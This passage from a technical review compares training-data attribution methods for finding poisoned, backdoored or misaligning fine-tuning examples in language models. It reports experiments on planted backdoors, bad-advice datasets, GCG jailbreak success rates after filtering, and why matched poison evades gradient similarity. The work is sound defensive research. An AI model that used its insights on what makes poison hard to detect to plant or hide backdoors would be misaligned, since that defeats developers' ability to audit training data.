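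When half the training examples were good advice and half bad, influence functions with EK-FAC separated them with an AUROC of 0.917. If only 5% of the examples were bad, about half of the top-scoring 5% would be bad at that AUROC, assuming that the scores of good and bad examples are normally distributed with equal spread. The safety classifier WildGuard had an AUROC of 0.9998. WildGuard's top 20% contained more bad advice than EK-FAC's, but removing EK-FAC's top 20% left models slightly less misaligned.

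Some bad advice does more damage than other bad advice. A model fine-tuned only on bad career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random 20% of the examples hardly changed this rate. Removing the 20% with the highest EK-FAC scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. Paulo and colleagues retrained the model 12 times for each selection, so these differences are less likely to be due to chance than differences between single runs.

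The result complicates every test that grades a ranking against labels. AUPRC and AUROC penalize a ranking for placing a weak poisoned example below a clean one, even if the poisoned example had little effect. This objection applies less to the ScienceQA backdoor, because its poisoned examples all follow one pattern and TracIn's ranking also passed the retraining check.

Paulo and colleagues also found that the cosine similarity of gradients from the last checkpoint did nearly as well as EK-FAC at choosing which bad advice to remove, so a single late checkpoint can be enough. Their setting avoids two of the problems in the ScienceQA backdoor. The bad advice takes up the whole response instead of one token, and there is no trigger that would let the model learn good and bad advice as separate cases.

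Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, changed the behaviour measure in a different way. They replaced the query's output with the strength of a concept, such as "evil", in the model's hidden activations. If $a_\ell$ is the vector of activations at layer $\ell$ and $v$ is a direction associated with the concept, the measure is

$$B(q;\theta) = v^\top a_\ell(q;\theta).$$

The concept measure uses the same EK-FAC approximation and training gradients as ordinary influence functions. The tests used four fine-tuning sets, each half benign and half misaligned, covering opinions, medical advice, code and arithmetic. When Qwen2.5-7B was retrained on filtered data, the concept measure gave better control than ordinary influence functions over how "evil" the model's answers were on all four sets. It took 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, about the same as the 1,161 seconds for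 ordinary influence functions. A much simpler score, the dot product of $v$ with a training example's activations, took 57 seconds. In many settings, this score and another approximation that also avoids parameter gradients did about as well as influence functions, so the benefit of defining the behaviour better does not depend entirely on gradients.

### When clean and harmful examples look different

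If grad -based methods struggle mainly because poisoned and clean examples are similar, they should do better when the clean examples are on a different topic. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, so a method could find the harmful half by recognising finance. For each method, they removed the half of the set it ranked highest and fine-tuned the model again.

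| Method | Share of risky advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe on activations | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, EK-FAC's 70.8% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.78, lower than the 0.917 it reached in the experiment by Paulo and colleagues, where both halves consisted of advice. Dissimilar data are therefore not enough for a good ranking. The comparison does not show that dissimilar data are harder to rank, because the two experiments used different data, queries and training settings.

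The activation-change method compares how fine-tuning shifted the model's activations on a training example with how it shifted them on queries that bring out the behaviour. It removed slightly fewer risky-advice examples than EK-FAC but reduced misalignment much more. Either the examples it removed were more damaging, as in the experiments on bad advice, or chance differences between training runs account for part of the gap.

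### Filtering a large dataset

Reddy and colleagues then filtered Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 fine-tuning examples with no deliberately planted poison. They computed gradients with a small model, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, and compared each example with 43,469 unsafe responses from another collection. They removed the 20% of examples most similar to those responses and called the remaining set SafeTulu. They then fine-tuned four models on SafeTulu and attacked them with GCG, a method that searches for a string of tokens that makes a model comply with a harmful request. The table gives the attack's success rate in per cent.

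| Model | Full set | Random 20% removed | 20% removed by a language-model judge | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 41.3 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 7.0 |

SafeTulu gave the lowest attack success rate on every model and also did best against a second attack, which spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation. Scores on general ability tests stayed mostly similar. The gradients therefore contained useful information about which examples weaken a model's safety, even though they came from a smaller model than the ones Reddy and colleagues protected.

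On Llama-3.2, removing 5%, 10% and 20% of the examples, chosen by gradients, lowered the attack's success rate to 35.0%, 33.7% and 30.3%. Removing 40% raised it to 39.0%, slightly above the rate with the full set, possibly because the additional examples included many that help keep a model safe.

There are signs of this at 20% too. The filter removed about 40% of the examples from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, the parts of Tulu 3 that teach models how to handle harmful requests. One removed example is a request for illegal pornography followed by a plain refusal. Its subject resembles that of the unsafe responses, but its answer is what a developer would want the model to learn. Removing it would be a serious mistake in a matched test, where the task is to tell the refusal from a compliant answer to the same request.

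One possible remedy is to subtract similarity to safe answers. Reddy and colleagues compared SafeTulu with an earlier gradient-based filter that does this with safe and unsafe answers to the same requests. The earlier filter did worse than SafeTulu on all four models, with success rates of 46.3%, 35.3%, 49.0% and 9.3%. The filters differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the subtraction. Still, a filter can apparently make models safer without distinguishing matched examples well, and contrasting matched answers does not guarantee a better filter.

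## Measurements of what gradient similarity reflects

Gradients of short-answer examples align mainly when the examples share an answer format, and hardly at all when they share only a task. Response length also matters, because short responses tend to have larger gradients. Neither answer format nor length distinguishes a poisoned example from a similar clean one. Comparing two minimally different queries, or replacing the query's loss with a measure of a concept, removes some of these effects, but how much this helps depends on the behaviour being studied.

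### Answer format against task

Format and content are usually correlated. For instance, tests of factual knowledge tend to be multiple-choice, so a method that matches formats and a method that matches knowledge would give similar scores. To separate the two, Kim and colleagues rewrote questions from each of five benchmarks in seven answer formats.

| Class of format | Formats | Example answer |
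|---|---|---|
| Binary judgment | True/False, Yes/No | True |
| Choice of four | A–D, a–d, W–Z, 1–4 | B |
| Structured text | JSON | {"answer": "Paris"} |

The benchmarks cover trivia, reading comprehension, school arithmetic, science and predicting the output of code. Pairing each benchmark with each format gives 35 datasets. Kim and colleagues took 64 examples from each dataset and computed the gradient of the loss on the answer alone. They left out the parameters that turn tokens into vectors and back, so that shared answer tokens could not create similarity by themselves. For each pair of datasets, they averaged the cosine similarity between gradients over all 4,096 pairs of examples.

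Noise in individual gradients pulls this average towards zero, and by different amounts for different datasets. The correction assumes that each gradient is a direction common to its dataset plus independent noise. If $\hat c(A,B)$ is the average cosine between datasets $A$ and $B$, and $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the average cosines between different examples within each, the corrected alignment is

$$\tilde c(A,B) = \frac{\hat c(A,B)}{\sqrt{c_A c_B}}.$$

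For example, if examples within each dataset have an average cosine of 0.1, and examples from different datasets 0.04, the corrected alignment is 0.4.

The corrected alignment was about 0.4 between datasets with the same class of format but different tasks, and close to 0 between versions of the same benchmark in different classes of format. The 280 pairs that shared neither task nor class of format averaged −0.001, with a standard deviation of 0.008, so Kim and colleagues treated anything within 0.02 of zero as no alignment.

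The pattern held in eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. It also held at ten Pythia checkpoints and at ten checkpoints from OLMo's original training, from one billion to four trillion tokens. It persisted through the later stages that turn OLMo into an assistant. The tests covered only English questions, and JSON was the only structured format.

### What the dataset averages leave out

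The corrected figure describes whole datasets, but attribution ranks single examples by their uncorrected gradients. In the example above, pairs of individual gradients would have an average cosine of only 0.04. The correction also treats everything specific to one question as noise, including content an auditor may want to trace.

Averaging over a dataset also removes the difference between answers. Suppose a model gives A and B a probability of 0.3 each, and all other tokens a combined 0.4. The error signal is $(-0.7, 0.3, 0.4)$ if the training text has A and $(0.3, -0.7, 0.4)$ if it has B. Their cosine is −0.35. Over a dataset with equally many As and Bs, the average is $(-0.2, -0.2, 0.4)$, which makes both letters more likely and everything else less likely. The average reflects the answer format but not the choice of letter, which distinguishes a wrong answer from a right one.

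Fine-tuning probably weakens the part due to format, because once the model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, the two signals are exactly opposite and average to zero. Kim and colleagues did not fine-tune their models on the 35 datasets, but an auditor usually examines a model that has already learned the formats in its training set.

They did not plant any poison either, so any conclusion from them about poisoned examples is an inference. If poisoned and clean examples share a format, that similarity raises both scores by about the same amount, so it cannot separate them, but it need not ruin the ranking. In the science-question backdoor, every response is an explanation followed by a letter, so format adds roughly the same amount to every score, and TracIn still found most of the poison with a suitable behaviour measure. Format could do more damage in a mixed collection such as Alpaca,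 where a query answered with a list may give clean lists higher scores than poisoned paragraphs.

### Formats in LESS's selections

Kim and colleagues also sorted LESS's selected examples, released by Xia and colleagues, by format. They used a set of simple rules, which matched hand labels on 27 of 30 examples. For each benchmark, the selection contained disproportionately many examples in that benchmark's own format.

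| Target benchmark | Its answer format | Share of selection relative to share of pool |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Letter | 3.7 times |
| BBH | Step-by-step reasoning | 2.4 times |
| TydiQA | Short answer | 1.9 times |

Letter answers made up only 0.9% of the pool, so the MMLU figure of 3.7 times that share is only about 3% of the selection, or some 450 of 13,533 examples. Long answers made up 68% of the pool but about 14% of the selection, so most of the selected examples must have had short answers, yes/no answers or step-by-step reasoning. The BBH figure falls to 1.7 if every example from the pool's reasoning collection counts as step-by-step reasoning.

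A skew of this kind is weaker evidence than the experiment with 35 datasets, because examples with the same format may also share content. The skew isn't necessarily a fault, since Kim and colleagues accept that training on the right format often raises benchmark scores. They dispute only what can be inferred about reasoning from the selections.

### Meaning in longer texts

Gradients can reflect meaning when the loss covers a whole text. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients of 1,000 educational web documents with those of altered versions of each document. Some versions were translated into Chinese, French or German, and others had missing words, random characters or alternating capitals. In weaker models, the gradients of several kinds of altered version were no closer to the original's than an unrelated English document's was.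 In more capable models they were consistently closer, and larger models needed fewer training steps to reach a given level of separation.

This does not contradict the result on formats, because the two studies computed the loss on different tokens. Kazdan and colleagues included every token of the document, so the model had to predict the content. In the format study the model had to predict only a short answer, and the question affected the gradient only as input.

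Sensitivity to meaning would not help much with matched poison. A poisoned example and its clean twin share nearly all of their meaning as well as their format, so a model that recognises paraphrases may give them even more similar gradients.

The similarity of two texts also does not predict the similarity of their gradients well. *GradientSpace* (2025) compared 500 pairs of sentences on Llama-2-7B and found that the similarity of their embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning) correlated poorly with the similarity of their LoRA gradients. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, fine-tuned seven models on each of five datasets and found a negligible correlation between gradient-based and embedding-based rankings.

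Schoenegger and Roth also read a small sample of the examples that each method placed close together. Examples with similar gradients often had a similar structure or kind of response but few keywords in common. Some groups mixed refusals of unsafe requests with statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date. An auditor therefore can't reliably tell from the text alone which clean examples a gradient-based method will confuse with the poison.

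### Response length

Xia and colleagues, who switched LESS to cosine similarity because dot products favour short responses, describe a simple model of why this happens. Each token's gradient is a part shared by the whole response, $\mu$, plus independent noise of typical length $\sigma$. For a response of $T$ tokens, the average then has a length of roughly

$$\sqrt{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \sigma^2/T}.$$

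If the shared part has length 1 and each token's noise has length 3, the gradient has length 3.2 for a single token and 1.04 when averaged over 100 tokens. A dot product would give the single token about three times as much weight just because its gradient is longer. Xia and colleagues doubt that the noise is independent, since the tokens of a response depend on one another, but measured gradients do shrink as responses get longer.

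Li and colleagues found in 2025 that gradient lengths have a long tail, with the largest values among short responses. *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* reports a consistent negative correlation between gradient length and the number of response tokens as Llama-2-7B trained on 10,000 instructions. This effect can dominate a ranking of examples. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) scores each example by how much it weakens a model's safety, and without normalisation the 1,000 highest-scoring examples averaged only 12 tokens. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples with an average of three tokens gave the lowest attack success rate of the five subsets compared, at 1.82%, so short responses were not dangerous in themselves.

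Besides cosine similarity, a common remedy is layer normalisation, which rescales each layer's gradient before taking dot products. Li and colleagues tested both in 2025. The table gives the share of poisoned examples among the top 250 ranked examples for the first two tasks and the top 100 for the others. These cutoffs match the number of poisoned examples planted. Each cell lists the results for Llama-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, in that order.

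| Task | Chance | TracIn | TracIn, layers normalised | LESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 0.05 | 0.132, 0.210, 0.168 | 0.188, 0.242, 0.228 | 0.240, 0.292, 0.243 |
| "TY" backdoor | 0.05 | 0.062, 0.065, 0.050 | 0.068, 0.066, 0.049 | 0.072, 0.077, 0.049 |
| Silver to sodium | 0.10 | 0.367, 0.463, 0.415 | 0.243, 0.317, 0.237 | 0.177, 0.228, 0.212 |
| Canada to Korea | 0.10 | 0.338, 0.443, 0.379 | 0.291, 0.324, 0.281 | 0.215, 0.247, 0.255 |

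Normalisation helped with harmful examples and hurt with false facts, which fits the idea that TracIn did better on false facts partly because their responses are short. Normalisation changed almost nothing on the backdoor, where the poison adds only a short insult to an ordinary answer. Length bias is a flaw in dot products, but it doesn't explain why they fail on poison that is about as long as the clean data.

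Normalisation can matter much more at the top of the ranking. On Llama-3-8B, layer normalisation raised the share of harmful examples in TracIn's top ten from 19% to 92%, although fewer than a quarter of the top 250 were harmful.

Cosine similarity doesn't remove every effect of length. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (2025) compared influence scores for seven target tasks. Across six of them, average influence correlated with target response length at −0.769. MMLU had the shortest responses and the highest average influence, yet its benchmark score got worse. Kim and colleagues cite this as a length effect within LESS. However, six tasks is a small sample, the seventh did not fit the pattern, and the correlation across individual examples was only −0.083.

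### Removing a property from the training corpus

Comparing gradients shows what they have in common, but not whether the model learned anything from the highest-scoring examples. To check this, Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus after removing every sentence they could find with a certain grammatical property. They kept only the test pairs that the full model got right and the other model got wrong. For those pairs, the removed sentences should get high influence scores.

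They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens and scored a sample of five million sentences. The table shows how often the largest model chose the correct sentence of a pair, where guessing would give 50%, and what percentage of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the property. Gradient similarity here is the cosine at the final checkpoint. TrackStar and K-FAC each add a different correction for curvature.

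| Property and example | Accuracy with / without the sentences | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives: "The boy hurt himself" | 75.0 / 49.9 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |
| Negative polarity: "I'm not playing anymore" | 86.0 / 54.0 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Quantifiers after "there": "There are few cars" | 98.1 / 91.3 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Wh-islands: "Which girls ran?" | 58.7 / 44.5 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |

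These rankings used the score for the correct sentence of a pair minus the score for the incorrect one. K-FAC did best on all four properties, so the curvature correction seems to have helped. But most of the sentences it ranked highest for reflexives did not contain a reflexive.

BM25, a standard keyword search, found reflexives perfectly under the same contrast, because subtraction leaves little besides the word "himself". When K-FAC did find a reflexive, the pronoun matched the one in the query 96% of the time. For reflexives and wh-islands, K-FAC was only slightly more precise on pairs the model had learned from the removed sentences than on other pairs. Its scores may therefore reflect the query's wording as much as what the model learned from those sentences.

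Facts were harder to isolate. Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences that contained both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and sentences that mentioned only one part, if that part was not too common. Accuracy fell only from 18.8% to 15.1% on the general corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% on Wikipedia. This left 52 facts for the general corpus and 261 for Wikipedia that only the models trained on the full data had learned. For these facts, at most 35% and 26% of the top ten sentences, respectively, mentioned both parts.

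Some errors on facts came from normalisation. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 22% of the top ten results were fragments without a proper verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues explain that a single name accounts for more of the gradient in a very short text, and rescaling every gradient to the same norm gives that name more weight. Normalisation can therefore bring back a preference for short text in another form.

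An attribution method can be right to rank a sentence highly even when the sentence lacks the property. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it could help a model learn which pronoun goes with "boy". *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* examined 15 grammatical phenomena and found that direct examples made up at most 34.1% of the 60,000 most influential sentences. Removing the 60,000 most influential sentences that were not direct examples lowered accuracy more than removing similar random ones, by a median of about 12 percentage points. Clean examples may likewise contribute to a planted behaviour, in which case a method that ranks some of them highly is partly right.

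### One query or a contrast between two

An auditor often has the faulty output but no matching correct one. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore also ranked sentences by their scores for the correct sentence alone. For quantifiers, wh-islands and facts, this worked about as well as the contrast. For reflexives and negative polarity, the contrast was much more precise than either sentence alone.

The difference depends on how much the rest of the sentence affects the score. In "The boy hurt himself", only one of the four words is a reflexive, so training sentences about boys or injuries can score highly without containing one. Subtracting the score for "The boy hurt herself" cancels most of the effect of the shared words. Suppose a training sentence about an injured boy scores 0.50 for the correct query and 0.49 for the wrong one, while a sentence with "himself" about something else scores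 0.20 and 0.05. The injury sentence ranks first on the correct query alone, but the "himself" sentence ranks first after the subtraction, at 0.15 against 0.01.

Using only the wrong sentence, with the sign reversed, worked worse than using only the right one. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that the wrong sentence is one of many possible errors. "The boy hurt themselves" would have been an equally good choice.

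For a planted wrong answer, the roles are reversed, because the poison taught the faulty output and the correct answer is the one to subtract. A contrast is easy to build when the answer is a letter, but harder when the whole response is harmful, because no single harmless response exists to compare it with. Using a contrast also doesn't always improve results. In the science-question backdoor, TracIn found slightly more of the poison with the logit of the planted letter than with its margin over the other letters.

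### A concept in place of an output

Kowal and colleagues measure how strongly a concept is present in the model's activations, which removes the need for a matching output. They argue that a loss on one response ties the score to that response's wording, even though a trait such as flattery can be expressed in many ways.

In the three-part formula for a score, this changes the behaviour signal. For an ordinary loss, the signal depends on every token of the query's response. For a concept, it is a fixed direction $v$ in the activations of one layer, and the query matters only through the way its activations depend on the parameters. With the inverse Hessian replaced by the identity, the score is, up to its sign,

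$$v^\top J_q J_z^\top\, \nabla_a L(z).$$

Here $\nabla_a L(z)$ is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the layer's activations, and $J_q$ and $J_z$ describe how those activations change with the parameters.

Kowal and colleagues derive two faster scores from this. Replacing $J_qJ_z^\top$ with the identity leaves $v^\top\nabla_a L(z)$, which no longer involves a query. They then approximate the gradient by a difference in activations, between the training response $y$ and the response $y'$ that the model itself would give to the same prompt $x$:

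$$v^\top\big(a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big).$$

This took 142 seconds for 1,000 examples, about an eighth of the time the full concept measure took. Dropping the second term leaves the plain dot product of $v$ with a training example's activations, which was faster still. The second term lowers the scores of examples that resemble what the model would generate anyway. It cannot help separate twins with the same prompt, because the model's own response is the same for both and cancels when their scores are compared.

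The full concept measure improves only the query's side of the comparison, so averaging over tokens, fading error signals and differences in length still affect the training gradients.

The method also requires a direction that represents the behaviour. Kowal and colleagues tested "evil" and sycophancy on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with broadly consistent results. Both traits can affect the tone and content of an entire answer. A backdoor that changes one letter when a note appears may not have such a direction, and Kowal and colleagues did not test that kind of backdoor.

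## Comparisons with actual retraining

Influence functions often predict poorly how a neural network would change if it were retrained without a given example. Better approximations improve these predictions, but accuracy alone would not be enough to find poisoned examples, because removing one of many similar poisoned examples has almost no effect.

### The fragility debate

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence functions with retraining on a range of networks. They removed one training example at a time, continued training from the trained parameters, and measured how the loss on a test example changed. On Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, they could compute the Hessian exactly, and the predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and 0.51 without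 it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

The predictions were usually less accurate for larger networks. On handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters, 0.51 for one with 44,000 and 0.22 for the much larger ResNet-50. These figures are for the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the highest influence scores. In the smallest network, the predictions were much less accurate for training images with lower scores.

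Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that influence functions estimate something other than the effect of retraining, and estimate it well. They split the disagreement between the two into five parts:

1. **Starting point.** Retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum from the one the model reached before. An influence function describes only a small move away from the trained parameters.
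2. **Damping.** Adding $\lambda I$ to the Hessian is equivalent to penalising movement away from those parameters.
3. **Unfinished training.** If the model had not converged, further training changes it whether or not an example is missing.
4. **Linearisation.** The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
5. **Solver error.** Methods such as LiSSA only approximate the inverse Hessian.

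Bae and colleagues split the gap between influence function estimates and actual retraining into five parts. Three are differences between the result of retraining and the quantity that influence functions approximate in neural networks. They arise because retraining starts from scratch rather than from the trained weights, because that quantity includes a penalty for moving away from those weights, and because the original training was unfinished. The other two are errors in computing that quantity, one from linearization and one from solving the resulting equations approximately. For most neural networks, these two errors were at least ten times smaller than the other parts. In a small transformer trained on news text, unfinished training contributed most to the gap.

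Basu and colleagues report that retraining from scratch and continuing from the trained parameters gave similar results, while Bae and colleagues found that the results differed greatly. Both groups report that weight decay brings influence-function estimates closer to the results of retraining.

### The proximal Bregman response function

The quantity that Bae and colleagues say influence functions estimate is the proximal Bregman response function. Let $\hat\theta$ be the trained parameters, converged or not, and $f(x,\theta)$ the model's outputs on input $x$. The function gives the parameters

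$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_i\big(f(x_i,\theta),\, f(x_i,\hat\theta)\big) \;-\; \epsilon L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2.$$

The middle term rewards a higher loss on the example $z$, and $\epsilon = 1/n$ corresponds to removing it. The last term keeps the parameters close to where they were. The first term keeps the model's outputs on the training data close to what they were, using the Bregman divergence

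$$D_i(y,\hat y) = L_i(y) - L_i(\hat y) - \nabla L_i(\hat y)^\top (y-\hat y),$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$ as a function of the outputs. This is the height of the loss above its tangent at the current output. For the squared error $\frac12(y-t)^2$ it is $\frac12(y-\hat y)^2$, so the training label $t$ drops out. In effect, the model's own current predictions replace the labels, which makes $\hat\theta$ the best solution at $\epsilon = 0$ even if training stopped early.

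To test this, Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, and compared the predicted changes in test loss with three alternatives. The table gives the rank correlations for networks trained on handwritten digits.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continued training | Response function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
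| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Each figure is based on only 20 examples, so a difference of a few tenths could be chance, but the last column is consistently higher than the other two. Influence functions also matched retraining almost perfectly for logistic regression, which has a single minimum.

Bae and colleagues conclude that the response function could replace leave-one-out retraining as the standard for many purposes, including finding mislabelled examples. It is less suitable for finding a backdoor that the model learned from many examples. The first term of the formula covers every training example, so it penalizes the model for moving away from the planted answer on any poisoned prompt, including the one whose influence is being measured.

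In the earlier toy calculation with 250 poisoned examples, the undamped response function for one poisoned example exactly equals that example's tiny leave-one-out effect. An influence function can therefore match its proper target closely and still give every poisoned example a very small score.

### Better curvature

Hong found that a more accurate Hessian gives more accurate influence scores. The experiments used small networks trained on 1,617 images of digits, each 8×8 pixels. Hong varied the networks' training time, depth and width to change how much error each of K-FAC's simplifications introduced.

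Most of the loss in accuracy came from K-FAC's eigenvalues, which EK-FAC corrects, so EK-FAC's extra pass over the training data seems worthwhile if the goal is to predict retraining. Wang and colleagues' ASTRA uses EK-FAC to speed up an iterative method similar to LiSSA. According to Hong, ASTRA needs fewer iterations and gives more accurate attributions than EK-FAC alone.

Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear benefit from the eigenvalue correction in their experiments on grammar and facts, so they used plain K-FAC. The two results are compatible because Sindlinger and colleagues compressed the gradients first and counted how many of the highest-ranked sentences had a certain property, rather than trying to predict the effect of removal.

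Finding poisoned examples is also a different goal from predicting the results of retraining, and a more accurate curvature estimate can make them harder to find, as in the earlier example with 250 identical poisoned gradients.

### Following the whole training run

Another way to improve the estimate is to follow a missing example's effect through the rest of training. Suppose plain gradient descent uses $z$ at step $s$ and ends after $T$ steps. To first order, leaving $z$ out of that step changes the query's final loss by

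$$\eta_s\,\nabla L(q,\theta_T)^\top \left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_t H_t)\right]\nabla L(z,\theta_s),$$

apart from a constant for the batch size. Here $H_t$ is the Hessian on the batch at step $t$. Each factor in the product describes how one later step shrinks or preserves the change. TracIn leaves out this product and takes the query's gradient at the same checkpoint as the training example's.

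The product connects TracIn with influence functions. Suppose training uses $z$ at each of 50 steps with a learning rate of 0.1, and $z$'s gradient and the curvature $h$ stay constant. Adding up the effects of all 50 steps gives the gradient a weight of $(1-(1-0.1h)^{50})/h$.

| Curvature | TracIn's weight | Weight after following the run | Inverse Hessian's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.995 | 1 |
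| 0.1 | 5 | 3.95 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 4.88 | 100 |

In the steep direction, later steps undo most of an early step's effect, and the result is close to what the inverse Hessian gives. In the flattest direction, training ends long before it reaches the minimum, so TracIn is nearly right and the inverse Hessian gives a weight 20 times too large.

SOURCE (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar shortcut, dividing training into a few segments and treating the curvature as constant within each. MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) differentiates through the actual training run, working backwards from the query's final loss to the weight of every training example. Sindlinger and colleagues expect both methods to come closer to leave-one-out effects, but did not test them because they are hard to scale to many queries.

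Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how accurate this kind of calculation is. To get the true values, they left an example out of a single training step and replayed the rest of the run. The formula above assumes plain gradient descent, but most language models are trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. AdamW keeps running averages that carry the effect of a missing example into later steps, so Deng and colleagues derived a version of the formula that tracks them. The table gives the rank correlations between the estimates and the true values at the highest and lowest learning rates tested.

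| Training run | Highest rate, plain formula | Highest rate, AdamW formula | Lowest rate, plain formula | Lowest rate, AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, digits | 0.075 | 0.205 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.015 | 0.090 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.372 | 0.734 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca | 0.156 | 0.276 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Matching the optimiser helped in every case. Most of the remaining error came from treating each update as linear. This error grows with the learning rate and the number of remaining steps, so the estimates were nearly perfect for examples used just before training ended and worst for those used early.

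That is inconvenient for tracing a backdoor, because poisoned examples are easiest to tell from their clean counterparts at early checkpoints. But tracing may not require an accurate estimate. TracIn did far better than LESS on the science-question models that Li and colleagues trained with AdamW, even though only LESS adjusts for Adam.

TracIn may have succeeded partly because it leaves out the product that accounts for later training steps. The full calculation lowers the score of an early poisoned example if later steps on other poisoned examples would have taught the model the backdoor anyway, but TracIn does not.

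### Exact rankings that disagree

Two methods can rank examples differently even when both are accurate. Li and colleagues showed this in 2026 on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. They used logistic regression with a small penalty on large parameters, so the training loss had a single minimum that they could find almost exactly. For each of 1,000 queries, they ranked 1,000 training examples in several ways.

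The rankings were compared using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. If there are no ties, two rankings put a fraction $(1+\tau)/2$ of all pairs in the same order.

| Comparison | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Query loss and answer logit | 0.408 | 70% |
| Query loss and margin over the strongest competitor | 0.747 | 87% |
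| Removing an example and adding a weight of 0.00001 | 0.980 | 99% |
| Removing an example and adding a weight of 0.1 | 0.771 | 89% |
| One training step and five steps | 0.957 | 98% |
| One training step and the inverse Hessian | 0.043 | 52% |

The last row compares the exact effect of one gradient step on an example with the inverse-Hessian response to giving that example slightly more weight. Li and colleagues computed both accurately, but the two rankings are almost unrelated. The rankings measure different effects, so better approximation could not make them agree. The second calculation used damping of 0.01, so it describes the response with a small penalty on parameter movement.

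The two rankings disagree less at the top of the list, which is the only part an auditor reads. They shared 38% of the examples in their top 5%, compared with 5% expected by chance. The comparison does not show which ranking is better at detecting poison, because the training set contained no poisoned examples.

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 images. The rankings from one step and from the inverse Hessian were again almost unrelated ($\tau$ = 0.058). This time, the rankings from removing an example and from giving it extra weight were also unrelated ($\tau$ between −0.052 and 0.060), and the two scores had the same sign in only 5% to 11% of cases. Unfinished training could explain the opposite signs. Further optimisation would lower the query's loss whether the example was removed or given extra weight, so the scores would have opposite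 signs after one was reversed to make them comparable.

### Chance differences between runs

Retraining is also a noisy standard. In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, Karthikeyan K and Anders Søgaard (2021) trained small networks to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, using 1,000 images. They measured leave-one-out effects for pairs of networks. The correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.043 when the networks differed only in their random initial parameters, and 0.112 when they differed only in the order of the training data.

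Scores that an auditor would treat as the truth for one network are therefore a poor guide to the scores for another network trained on the same data. Influence functions were just as unstable, with a correlation of 0.023 between initialisations. TracIn was much more stable, with a correlation of 0.782. A stable score can still be wrong, since ranking images by file size would be perfectly stable but would not measure their influence on the network.

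Averaging over 20 networks raised the correlation for leave-one-out effects from 0.238 to 0.595 on the digit task, but the correlation stayed near zero on a similar task with handwritten letters. Influence functions did not become more stable on either task.

Karthikeyan and Søgaard argue that planted poison is a better test than leave-one-out effects. They added a trigger to 100 zeros and relabelled them as ones, then averaged each method's scores over 20 networks. For every method, these averages were higher for the poisoned digits as a group than for the clean ones. On the letters, only TracIn and the cosine similarity of gradients picked out the poison. However, a higher group average does not guarantee that a method ranks individual examples well.

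The problem grows with the size of the dataset. Basu and colleagues tested influence functions on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, and found correlations below 0.15 between the estimates and the results of retraining. Training for two more epochs without removing any images lowered the loss on one of their two test images by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing one image.

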